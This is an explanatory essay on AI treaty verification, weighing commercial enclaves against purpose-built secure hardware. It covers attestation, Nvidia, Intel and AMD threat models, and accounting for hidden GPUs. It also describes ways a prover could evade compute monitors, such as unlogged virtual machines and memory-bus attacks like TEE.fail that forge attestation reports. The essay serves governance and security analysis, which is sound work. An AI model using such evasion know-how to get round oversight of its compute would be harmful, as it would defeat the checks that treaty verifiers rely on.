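# Whether AI treaty verification needs purpose-built secure hardware or can rely on commercial enclaves

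## What a treaty would ask of the hardware

AI treaty verification means checking whether states that have agreed to limit artificial intelligence keep to their agreement. No such treaty is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

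Researchers who plan for a stricter agreement usually start with the chips, because frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs thousands of specialised processors. Somebody can count these processors, seal them and connect them to a monitor, whereas data and algorithms travel as files. Researchers disagree about which hardware should produce the evidence. Some would use the security features that leading AI chips already contain, which cloud companies sell to customers with private data. Others hold that only hardware designed for the purpose can withstand tampering by a state that owns the machines. In some designs, the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

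### The prover, the verifier and the rules

Two terms in the literature, "prover" and "verifier", come from computer security. The prover is the state, together with its companies, that owns the AI hardware and must show that it complies with the treaty. The verifier is the state or body that checks the prover's claims, and the prover suspects it of spying. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be both prover and verifier.

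What the verifier needs to know depends on the rule. If a treaty allows only models that have passed agreed safety tests, the verifier has to find out which models run in the prover's data centers. If it halts the training of new models but lets companies go on serving existing ones, the verifier has to tell training from inference, the running of a finished model. To check a ceiling on training, the verifier needs a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps engineers use to measure computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds claims about where chips are and how a model scored on a test.

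*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier checks that the models and outputs were produced as the prover claims and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the verifier checks that known data centers have no unexplained activity and that no large hidden ones exist.

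A monitor that accounts for 99% of a data center's work could still miss a treaty violation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, imagines a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of the capacity. The 100 hidden chips would perform 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. That total is the strict training threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Gloria Z notes that the figures are rough.

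Naci Cankaya of MIRI expects that even an accurate count of training operations, or of the split between training and inference, would reveal too little about covert development. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as a covert influence campaign. A count of operations would show nothing unusual in that case. The choice of hardware thus depends partly on the treaty text, and a less demanding treaty could rely on simpler hardware.

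Neither commercial nor purpose-built security features help find undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as violations require less computing, this search will fail before the other parts of verification do. It puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. For anything smaller, the verifier depends on sales records, informants and tracking chips from the factory onwards.

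### Why each side wants proof without disclosure

Nuclear inspectors can tell power-station fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors at a data center have no equivalent measurement because, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains, computations leave no physical traces. They would have to look at the data to tell a permitted workload from a forbidden one.

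The prover has good reasons to refuse. The data include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also include training methods, customers' conversations and perhaps military work. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear exposing the ideas that keep them ahead. Harack adds that the verifier has secrets too. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass.

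Petrie and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to find or create a neutral inspector that all the major powers would trust to see everything and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack notes that both sides can read computer code line by line and confirm that it keeps only what it needs, whereas no one can make a human inspector forget.

Hardware that examines private data and releases only a verdict is therefore appealing. The verifier must believe that the prover cannot make the device produce false reports, and the prover must believe that it leaks nothing to the verifier. In small-scale demonstrations, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run mutually inspected code on data that each party kept private from the others. Harack thinks the method could work at scale today. But the participants in the demonstrations were on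 good terms, which a treaty between rivals could not assume.

### Terms

A commercial enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a commercial processor, meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator. Confidential computing is the commercial use of enclaves to run private workloads on machines that someone else operates. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it.

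Remote attestation lets an enclave's user learn what software the enclave has loaded. The chip signs a report of that software, and a distant party can check the signature.

All of a chip's signed reports depend on its root of trust, which is the secret key and circuitry inside it. In today's commercial chips, the manufacturer installs and certifies the key, so a verifier who doubts the manufacturer has reason to doubt every report.

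A cryptographic commitment is a short string, computed from data, that binds the prover to that data without revealing it. The prover gives the verifier the string and keeps the data. If the verifier later demands the data, anyone who receives it can recompute the string and check whether the prover has changed anything.

Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace of interference that an inspector will find. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference hard to carry out. A paper seal on a door is tamper-evident but stops nobody, while a steel door with no seal may stop most people but show no sign of anyone who got through. Some designs also respond to an intrusion by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

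### Two different adversaries

Commercial enclaves are designed to protect against a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder in the operator's systems. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes the usual adversary as privileged software on the same machine that tries to read the enclave's contents from outside. The chips must still be protected from physical tampering, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes as a limitation that customers must trust the cloud company to do this. That trust is reasonable for a bank renting machines from a large provider, which has locked cages, cameras and a reputation to lose.

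Under a treaty, the party under suspicion also controls physical access to the hardware. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and all its domestic companies work together to break the rules. They have unlimited time with the chips, and they can secretly test attacks on replicas of the monitoring equipment and use only the reliable ones. A government may also have leverage over the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

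Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert operation. They also raise the problem that states subject to verification may help design the hardware, which would affect purpose-built hardware most. For example, a state could steer the design towards a casing that is vulnerable to one kind of laser attack and keep the weakness secret.

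*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Firms would mostly attack software and license checks, and existing chip features can in principle deal with those attacks. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam, but this is slow and must be done one chip at a time, so Ansari considers it economically implausible for thousands of chips. Ansari is more worried about a backdoor inserted at the design or factory stage, which would affect an entire production run.

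The treaty adversary also has a handicap: it must stay hidden. A state that breaks the treaty openly has no further need to fool the monitors. Cankaya borrows the model of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

An attacker who does not mind discovery can try again after every failure, but one who must stay hidden loses at the first failure. Ansari reaches a similar standard by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, but the chips need not be impregnable. Petrie and Aarne agree with this standard for verification, but they ask for more where the hardware must also enforce the rules. A state that openly quits the treaty could assign thousands of experts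 to remove the controls from its chips, so the hardware would have to disable itself before they succeed.

This reassuring argument has two problems. First, the inequality works only if detection leads to blame, and a failed check may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya concedes that a prover who can pass off anomalies as malfunctions has less to fear, while a verifier who treats every fault as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. Second, a few compromised chips threaten the prover's secrets more than they threaten the evidence. Petrie and Aarne observe that evading limits on computing may take changes to thousands or millions of chips, but a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data. Evidence about a whole data center can therefore survive a few broken chips, provided that the keys from one chip do not let its owner forge reports for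 the rest.

### Who proposes what

The case for building on existing confidential computing is that it would save time and money. Harack, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote in April 2026 that the technology is "probably enough to get us started". Harack was referring to commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity, and would not rely on current versions to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break them. Gloria Z, who wrote during a MIRI fellowship but not on the institute's behalf, argues that customers are already paying for much of the engineering a treaty would need, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp use enclaves to offer AI services whose operators cannot read the conversations. Auditors could then add their own checks. But Gloria Z admits that a company gains little by hardening its product against a hostile state, so commercial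 demand may improve the technology a great deal without making it secure enough for a treaty.

Petrie and colleagues argue for dedicated modules in a proposal written for the British research funder ARIA. Their design, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor that monitors the chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules. The design would be open for all parties to audit and would withstand state-level tampering. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they warn that early ones may have to compromise on security.

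Cankaya rejects the idea that both sides could come to trust the same processor, whoever designs it. The MIRI working paper recommends that the field strongly de-prioritize attempts to build one. Each side would instead rely on its own simple devices and cross-check the other's, with network taps recording commitments to the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway on this principle in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The drawback is that cameras, sensors or guards have to watch the site for as long as the system runs.

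Many authors combine these approaches. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include verification mechanisms on the chip, and all four also include mechanisms off it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They class flexHEG with the network taps, so modules and taps are not clearly separate categories. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. Ansari assigns counters already present in chips to domestic rules and enclosed guarantee processors to international ones.

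Harack, Trager and colleagues give the fullest combination of commercial and purpose-built hardware in the Oxford initiative's 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. One scheme uses the confidential computing in existing chips, and the other uses new network hardware and enclosures. In both, the prover's machines produce commitments during normal work, and a neutral data center under joint control later checks the underlying data. States could run the two schemes side by side, each with its own root of trust, so that a flaw in one vendor's keys would not compromise both. Even for the scheme based on commercial chips, Harack and colleagues assume that both parties inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

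## How a commercial enclave would support a treaty claim

The first commercial enclaves were awkward to use. Intel's SGX, for example, protected a single program with little memory, and developers had to write software specially for it. Current AMD and Intel processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A customer can move an ordinary application into this "confidential virtual machine" with few changes. Nvidia has extended the protection to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

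Suppose a prover declares that a server ran an approved model on a certain input at a certain time and produced a certain output. The declaration contains only cryptographic commitments to the model, input and output. According to Gloria Z, the verifier must establish the accuracy (the work happened as described), adherence (the work followed the rules) and completeness (the prover left nothing out) of such declarations. Enclaves are most useful for accuracy and adherence.

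### One workload, step by step

The server's processor starts by running a fixed program from read-only memory. That program loads the firmware, the firmware loads the next layer, and so on up to the operating system and the software that runs the model. Before each component starts, the one before it computes the component's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and adds this to a register in the processor:

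new register value = hash(old register value, hash of next component).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. If the prover changes a component or the loading order, the final value will differ from the one the verifier expects. This procedure is called measured boot. Under a treaty, the measured software would include the code that logs each run and commits to its data.

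The processor also creates a temporary encryption key for the virtual machine. All data going from the processor to main memory passes through an encryption engine. The hypervisor, the operator's program for creating and scheduling virtual machines, still allocates memory to each machine, but it can read the contents only as ciphertext. It can also track which addresses the machine uses and when, which can reveal something about the work.

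The model's weights and the user's prompt then have to reach the GPU, which can compute on them only in unencrypted form. The connection to the GPU runs through hardware that the operator controls, and Nvidia has published little about how it protects this connection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the protection's design on the H100 chip by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers and intercepting calls from its closed software.

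The Nvidia GPU first starts a chain of small security processors and checks Nvidia's signature on their firmware. One of these processors then establishes a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine, and the two derive 44 keys from it for different channels and directions. To send a prompt, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared buffer that the operator can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Counters advance with every message, so if the operator records a message and sends it again, the copy will fail the integrity check.

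A firewall blocks the operator from accessing that protected memory and most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields returned values, and no public documentation explains what each register does.

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The main processor produces its own report on the virtual machine. Whoever requests the reports includes a fresh random number in the request, so that the prover cannot send an old report saved when the machine was running approved software.

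The checking software follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, and it checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Then it compares the GPU's measurements with a list of approved values, which also comes from Nvidia. These checks assume that the manufacturers have issued and guarded their keys honestly.

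A treaty verifier would also compare the software's hash with the hash of a program that both sides had reviewed. This works only if both sides can compile the source code into exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that most software does not yet meet this standard, and that it may be especially hard to meet for companies' inference programs, which are closed and complicated.

The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after these checks. The user's software likewise waits for them before sending a prompt. If the weights arrived earlier, they would sit in a machine that nobody had checked. Waiting protects the prover's secrets, but it does little to restrain the prover, who may have another copy of the weights and can load it on a machine outside the scheme.

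While the model runs, the attested software can enforce rules and record events. For example, it can send every prompt through a safety filter and add a summary of each run to a log that nobody can alter without detection. An auditor who has read the code and checked the attestation report then knows that the filter is in place, without reading anybody's conversations.

However, the report describes how the machine started, and the machine can change while it runs. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, it stressed the danger of leaving settings out of the measurement. If an operator can switch off a filter with an unmeasured setting, the signed report will show nothing wrong. Gloria Z suspects that such gaps are the most likely way for these systems to fail. The AI company Tinfoil addresses part of the problem by measuring a configuration file along with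 the software and running a small program at startup that enforces the file's settings.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the path to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia encrypted the contents of certain control messages but left much of the accompanying information exposed. An operator could use this information to follow what the GPU's control system was doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop messages. The team reported its findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the rest. They could not assess the path that carries most user data because Nvidia keeps that software closed. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, is less critical. The firm tested H100s with Intel processors in Google's cloud and found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but that some weaknesses still needed attention.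 Nvidia and its partners can fix problems like these, but researchers have to reverse-engineer the product to find them, which is a harder problem for a treaty.

### From a signed report to a verdict

Attestation can establish which program ran, but a verifier may also need to examine what the program produced. For instance, the treaty might forbid models that can help design a pathogen, and only testing a model can show whether it has that ability. Harack and colleagues propose running such tests in a neutral data center, with enclaves at both ends.

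In the prover's data center, the enclaves attest to their code during normal work and produce commitments to their inputs, outputs and any code the prover wants to hide. Both sides receive the commitments, but the prover keeps the data. Later, the prover encrypts the data and sends it to the neutral center. An enclave there decrypts it and recomputes the commitments, which will not match if the prover has substituted different data. The verifier's secret tests then run on the genuine data. Both sides see the result, and the center deletes the data.

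Testing the actual model or training data inside a neutral center gives the verifier much better evidence than a proxy such as electricity use. It also gives the prover some control over timing. A military could reveal a computation there months after running it.

Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to stop the prover from using a new model before the tests are over. The prover's hardware would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, so that neither could read it alone. The verifier would hand over its key after the model passed. This would give a prover that had spent heavily on training a strong reason to cooperate with the tests. But the arrangement would be only as secure as the commercial enclaves that enforce the encryption.

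The neutral center would ideally be in a country not closely aligned with either side. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building. If automated tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at selected data and send out a single yes or no. Harack and colleagues mention isolating the assessors for years to stop them from talking afterwards, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

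The scheme works only for rules that the parties can express as a test on digital data. A model that uses the internet while it works can also send and receive information that the commitments do not capture. Harack and colleagues think construction of the center could begin at once, but they know of no public, robust solution to its security problems and regard its feasibility as a major open question for AI verification.

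Both sides guard the hardware in the neutral center, which is close to the situation commercial enclaves were designed for. In the prover's data center, the enclave has to resist tampering by the owner of the building, so Harack and colleagues want the hardware there inspected and monitored too.

### What companies and institutes have demonstrated

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tested the basic procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the setup, which had a server at each organisation and an enclave in Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the questions. Staff on both sides read and approved the code, checked the enclave and sent in the real files. The whole process took 28 minutes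 and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The pilot used public files in place of secret ones. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but a leak from the enclave would not have harmed either of them.

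In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its proprietary models in a GPU enclave, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

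Google also ran the cloud where the tests took place, so, as in a treaty inspection, the party under examination owned the machines. But the evaluators had no reason to fear that Google would take its own servers apart to steal test questions. A state might well do so if the questions came from a rival's weapons laboratory.

A related prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran safety benchmarks in an Amazon enclave and produced attested results. It used CPUs, partly because confidential GPUs could not yet work together on larger models. Its measurements cover the firmware and the enclave's base software, so when researchers find a flaw in one version, auditors can stop accepting reports from machines that run it.

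Private AI services already use attestation every day. When someone opens a session with a service designed by Apple, Google or WhatsApp, the phone's software checks a signed report from the server, then opens an encrypted channel directly to the enclave. The companies also publish records of the software they run or let outsiders audit it. Otherwise, a company could connect one targeted user to a server running altered software while everyone else got the unaltered version.

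A treaty auditor could follow nearly the same procedure as the phone. Gloria Z suggests that companies let auditors request reports from all their deployments, which would identify the software without exposing the users. The strongest practical argument for commercial enclaves is probably that the equipment has to work every day for customers, and a treaty body could learn from its failures before depending on it.

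The services do not all use the same hardware, and audits do not always cover the enclaves. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. It examined the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the platform for Google's own AI chips, but its scope excluded the AMD-based confidential-computing platform. In a paper on confidential inference, the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish AI chips with built-in enclave support from designs that connect an ordinary AI chip to an enclave on the main processor. A verifier would have to assess each of these arrangements separately.

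### Large models and the cost in speed

Until recently, confidential computing on GPUs was of little use for the largest models, which do not fit on one chip. Nvidia's first version, on the Hopper generation, protected a single GPU. Nvidia later added a mode in which one confidential virtual machine could use eight Hopper GPUs, but it left the fast NVLink connections between them unencrypted to preserve performance. As late as August, Nvidia (2025) listed its newer B200 chip for single-GPU confidential computing only.

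Confidential computing is no longer limited to a single GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that its B200 and B300 systems now support it across up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink. A customer in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports having eight-GPU B200 systems in operation. Nvidia says its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that the platform was in full production for a launch in fall 2026.

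A rack of that size can hold very large models for inference. Frontier training uses thousands of chips across many racks, so the software would still have to protect the traffic between racks, and a verifier would have to combine the reports from all of them.

Nvidia measured how much confidential computing slows an eight-GPU B300 system running Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. It compared throughput with confidential computing on and off, for two prompt lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of just under 4% across the 14 results. The company's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is better than most of these results. Most of the slowdown comes from the extra work of sending each task to the GPU securely, so many small tasks lose more speed than a few large ones.

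These are Nvidia's figures for its own product, and its choice of baseline may make the performance loss look smaller. Nvidia ran the inference software with a memory option turned off that can speed up communication between GPUs. A customer who normally uses this option could lose more performance by switching to confidential mode.

*Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, a gentic.news article, reports a far larger slowdown. It describes a cloud operator's complaint that the same Qwen model ran 61% slower because confidential mode disables multicast, which lets one GPU send data to several others at once. This is weak evidence, because the site labels the article as AI-generated and the article relies on a secondhand account. Still, both figures could be right for different configurations, and a treaty body would want its own measurements before promising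 companies a small slowdown.

Even a 61% loss would be small compared with that of the main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof can show mathematically that a certain model produced a certain output, without revealing either and without trusting any chip, but Gloria Z reports that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. A company that would accept a 4% loss, and perhaps a larger one, could not operate at a thousandth of its normal speed.

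### The computing that no report mentions

A signed report covers one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine on the same server, with a forbidden model and no logging. The first machine cannot detect the second because the isolation that protects its secrets also prevents it from observing other virtual machines. The operator can also detach a GPU from an attested machine and attach it to another. A data center could therefore break the treaty while every report the verifier receives is valid.

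Gloria Z's example of a site with 10,000 GPUs shows how precise the accounting would have to be. At full speed, the 100 hidden chips would reach MIRI's strict threshold in about 116 days. Real training runs are slower, but even at 40% of full speed the hidden run would take 289 days, which is still short enough to matter. To keep a full-speed run below the threshold for a whole year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 32 of the GPUs, or 0.3% of the site. The permissible percentage error shrinks as data centers grow. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% could reach the threshold in less than 12 days.

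One response is to require repeated reports from every GPU. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which the verifier sends each device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds and expects a reply signed with the device's original key. A prover would then have little time to remove a device and modify it. But AI chips often fail, so a missed reply does not prove tampering, and a chip that replies on time may still do undeclared work between pings.

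The verifier would compare the prover's declarations with physical evidence from the site. Training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns, and training usually sends much more data between machines. If the prover declares only inference but its network traffic is typical of training, inspectors have a reason to investigate.

Power readings alone are unlikely to be enough. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed measurements inside a data center cannot yet reliably show what kind of work it is doing, even when the prover does not try to disguise it. In the 10,000-GPU example, a verifier would have to detect the power use of 100 chips while customer demand for the other 9,900 rose and fell. Network meters have a similar weakness if developers learn to train models with much less communication.

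Memory checks are more direct. The verifier can have a GPU run a quick calculation on a randomly chosen part of the model it is supposed to hold. If the data are not in the GPU's fast memory, the result will arrive too late. Confirming that approved data fill most of the memory also shows that there is little room for another model. The prover could still swap models between checks, so the checks have to come at unpredictable times.

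Recomputation can help detect exaggerated declarations. A prover could declare 1,000 GPU-hours for a job that took 900 and use the other 100 for something else. Auditors could rerun randomly chosen jobs in another enclave and compare the results and the resources used. Counters inside the chip might give finer detail, but researchers have shown that such counters can leak secrets from enclaves, so the prover would have grounds to object to their use.

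A prover who hides a large amount of work would have to fool all of these checks at once with consistent figures, which is much harder than fooling one. But nobody has yet shown that the combined checks can find a missing 1%, let alone 0.3%, and Gloria Z lists complete accounting among the problems that lack a settled design.

### What customers will pay for

Treaty verification and private AI services share many engineering problems. Both need enclaves large enough for frontier models, software that outsiders can check without learning trade secrets, and reports that cover everything that affects the result. Nvidia went from protecting one GPU to protecting a rack in only a few years, without any government ordering it to, which is good evidence for Gloria Z's argument that customers will pay for such work.

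Gloria Z hopes that customers' demand for proof will gradually make the hardware more open to inspection too. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Open designs would leave a verifier with less to take on trust, although factories and supply chains remain much harder to inspect.

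Commercial users can also let security decay. Gloria Z expects an attacker to look first for neglected updates, keys that nobody revoked and checks that programmers have quietly replaced with ones that do nothing. A company that loses money whenever a strict check interrupts its service has a reason to loosen the check, and most customers would never find out.

Commercial demand is also unlikely to solve the accounting problem. Someone who pays for a private conversation wants to know that the server handling it is secure, and does not care what the other 9,999 GPUs are doing. Customers can therefore fund much of the work of proving that a job was declared honestly, but governments would probably have to fund the search for undeclared jobs.

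## What an owner with physical access can do to an enclave

A cloud company that rents out a confidential virtual machine runs the hypervisor and owns the server. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that AMD designed its protections on the assumption that the company is untrusted as operator of the hypervisor but trusted as physical host. The chip blocks the company's software from reading a customer's memory, but the design relies on the restraint of technicians who could open the case and attach equipment to the running machine. Under a treaty, the prover would have both roles, and the verifier could not count on its restraint in either.

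### What the vendors promise and what they exclude

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of AI models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, even in shared or cloud environments. This includes protection against some physical interference. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker may tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, replace the GPU's firmware or remove the GPU from the machine. The threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles would discourage a government less than a thief with one stolen GPU, because a government can buy hundreds to practise on.

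Nvidia's protection also depends on Intel's or AMD's, because a confidential GPU works only with a confidential virtual machine on one of their processors. The virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and it is allowed to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that whoever breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A verifier therefore also has to check which attacks Intel and AMD exclude from their protection, including some that are far less invasive than opening a chip.

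AMD said in a presentation to developers that SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines, does not protect against "attacking voltage/data buses while system is running". The data buses include the wiring between the processor and its memory modules, which plug into sockets on the server's main board.

Intel's equivalent is TDX, which it sells alongside the server version of the older SGX. In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) promises to keep memory secret from software attacks, detect changes and prevent replay, in which an attacker puts old contents back. Against physical attacks, it promises only partial secrecy and no protection from replay. The basic mode does not detect changes made by physical attacks, while a stronger mode, which stores a check value with each block of memory, provides partial detection.

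A treaty negotiator who relied on Intel or AMD enclaves to protect against the machine's owner would be using them for a purpose that both manufacturers exclude in writing.

### Why larger enclaves got weaker encryption

The first version of SGX, made for personal computers, had stronger protection against physical attacks. It kept counters that let the processor detect whether anyone had altered memory or restored old contents. Further counters protected these in a tree whose top level was inside the chip, where an attacker could not easily reach it. The encryption also changed with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time.

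The tree slowed memory access because the processor had to fetch several levels of counters along with the data each time it read protected memory. The counters also took up memory themselves. Each added level multiplied the protected memory by eight but required another fetch. *SecScale* (2024) reports that this slowdown limited enclaves to between 128 and 256 megabytes. That is enough for a password manager but far too little for a large language model.

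Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves, so Intel removed the integrity tree from its server chips. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes the decision as a "performance vs security trade-off". The processor now only encrypts and decrypts data, which adds a small delay to each memory operation. According to *SecScale*, protected memory on servers can reach 512 gigabytes, at least 2,000 times the old limit.

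The replacement encryption is deterministic, so under the same key, identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory while the machine runs can therefore see when a value repeats, and can sometimes deduce the value. Seeing the memory only once, for example by stealing a module from a machine that is switched off, reveals little. Johnson and colleagues stated this limitation in 2021, four years before outsiders exploited it on a fully updated server.

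Programmers can reduce the leak by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that doing this once does not remove the pattern. The program has to change the random values with every write, which takes extra storage. That may be practical for a short key, but much less so for everything an AI service keeps in memory.

A treaty verifier needs large enclaves as much as Intel's commercial customers do, because AI models are large, but it cannot trust the people guarding the hardware in the way those customers can.

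### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

Two inexpensive physical attacks of the excluded kind were disclosed in the autumn of 2025. Both require someone to fit a device inside the server, and both appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* needed less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises. The attack works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory, and affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected. AMD's Zen 5 processors are also affected. AMD had added a feature to them that hides even the encrypted data from the hypervisor,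 but it does not hide the data from somebody with access to the memory bus.

On fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating, the team obtained the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. With it, the team could sign any report, including reports for software running with no protection at all. On AMD machines, the team extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. It could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads outside any enclave. It did not break into an Nvidia GPU to do this, because it could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as its own.

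This result is more serious for a treaty than the theft of one customer's data, because a prover who can forge attestation reports can run something else on a declared server and still send the verifier the expected answer.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham, is cheaper still. According to KU Leuven, it costs less than 50 euros and requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with the older DDR4 memory, and lets the attacker read protected memory, corrupt it or replay old contents. Intel and AMD introduced software fixes after an attack by the same group in 2024, but KU Leuven reports that these did not fix the underlying hardware flaw.

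Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its bulletin on Battering RAM, that it would release no mitigations, and repeated this for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Any affected server covered by a treaty would stay vulnerable until its owner replaced the processor.

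### What vendors fixed in 2026, and what they did not

AMD has fixed some physical weaknesses even though its threat model excludes them. Its current firmware checks the memory layout when the machine starts and reports in the attestation that the check took place. In December 2025, AMD began releasing updates for several generations of its EPYC server processors after academics found a way for someone with physical access to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as defense in depth. Asad and colleagues take such steps as a sign that AMD is narrowing the range of physical weaknesses it excludes.

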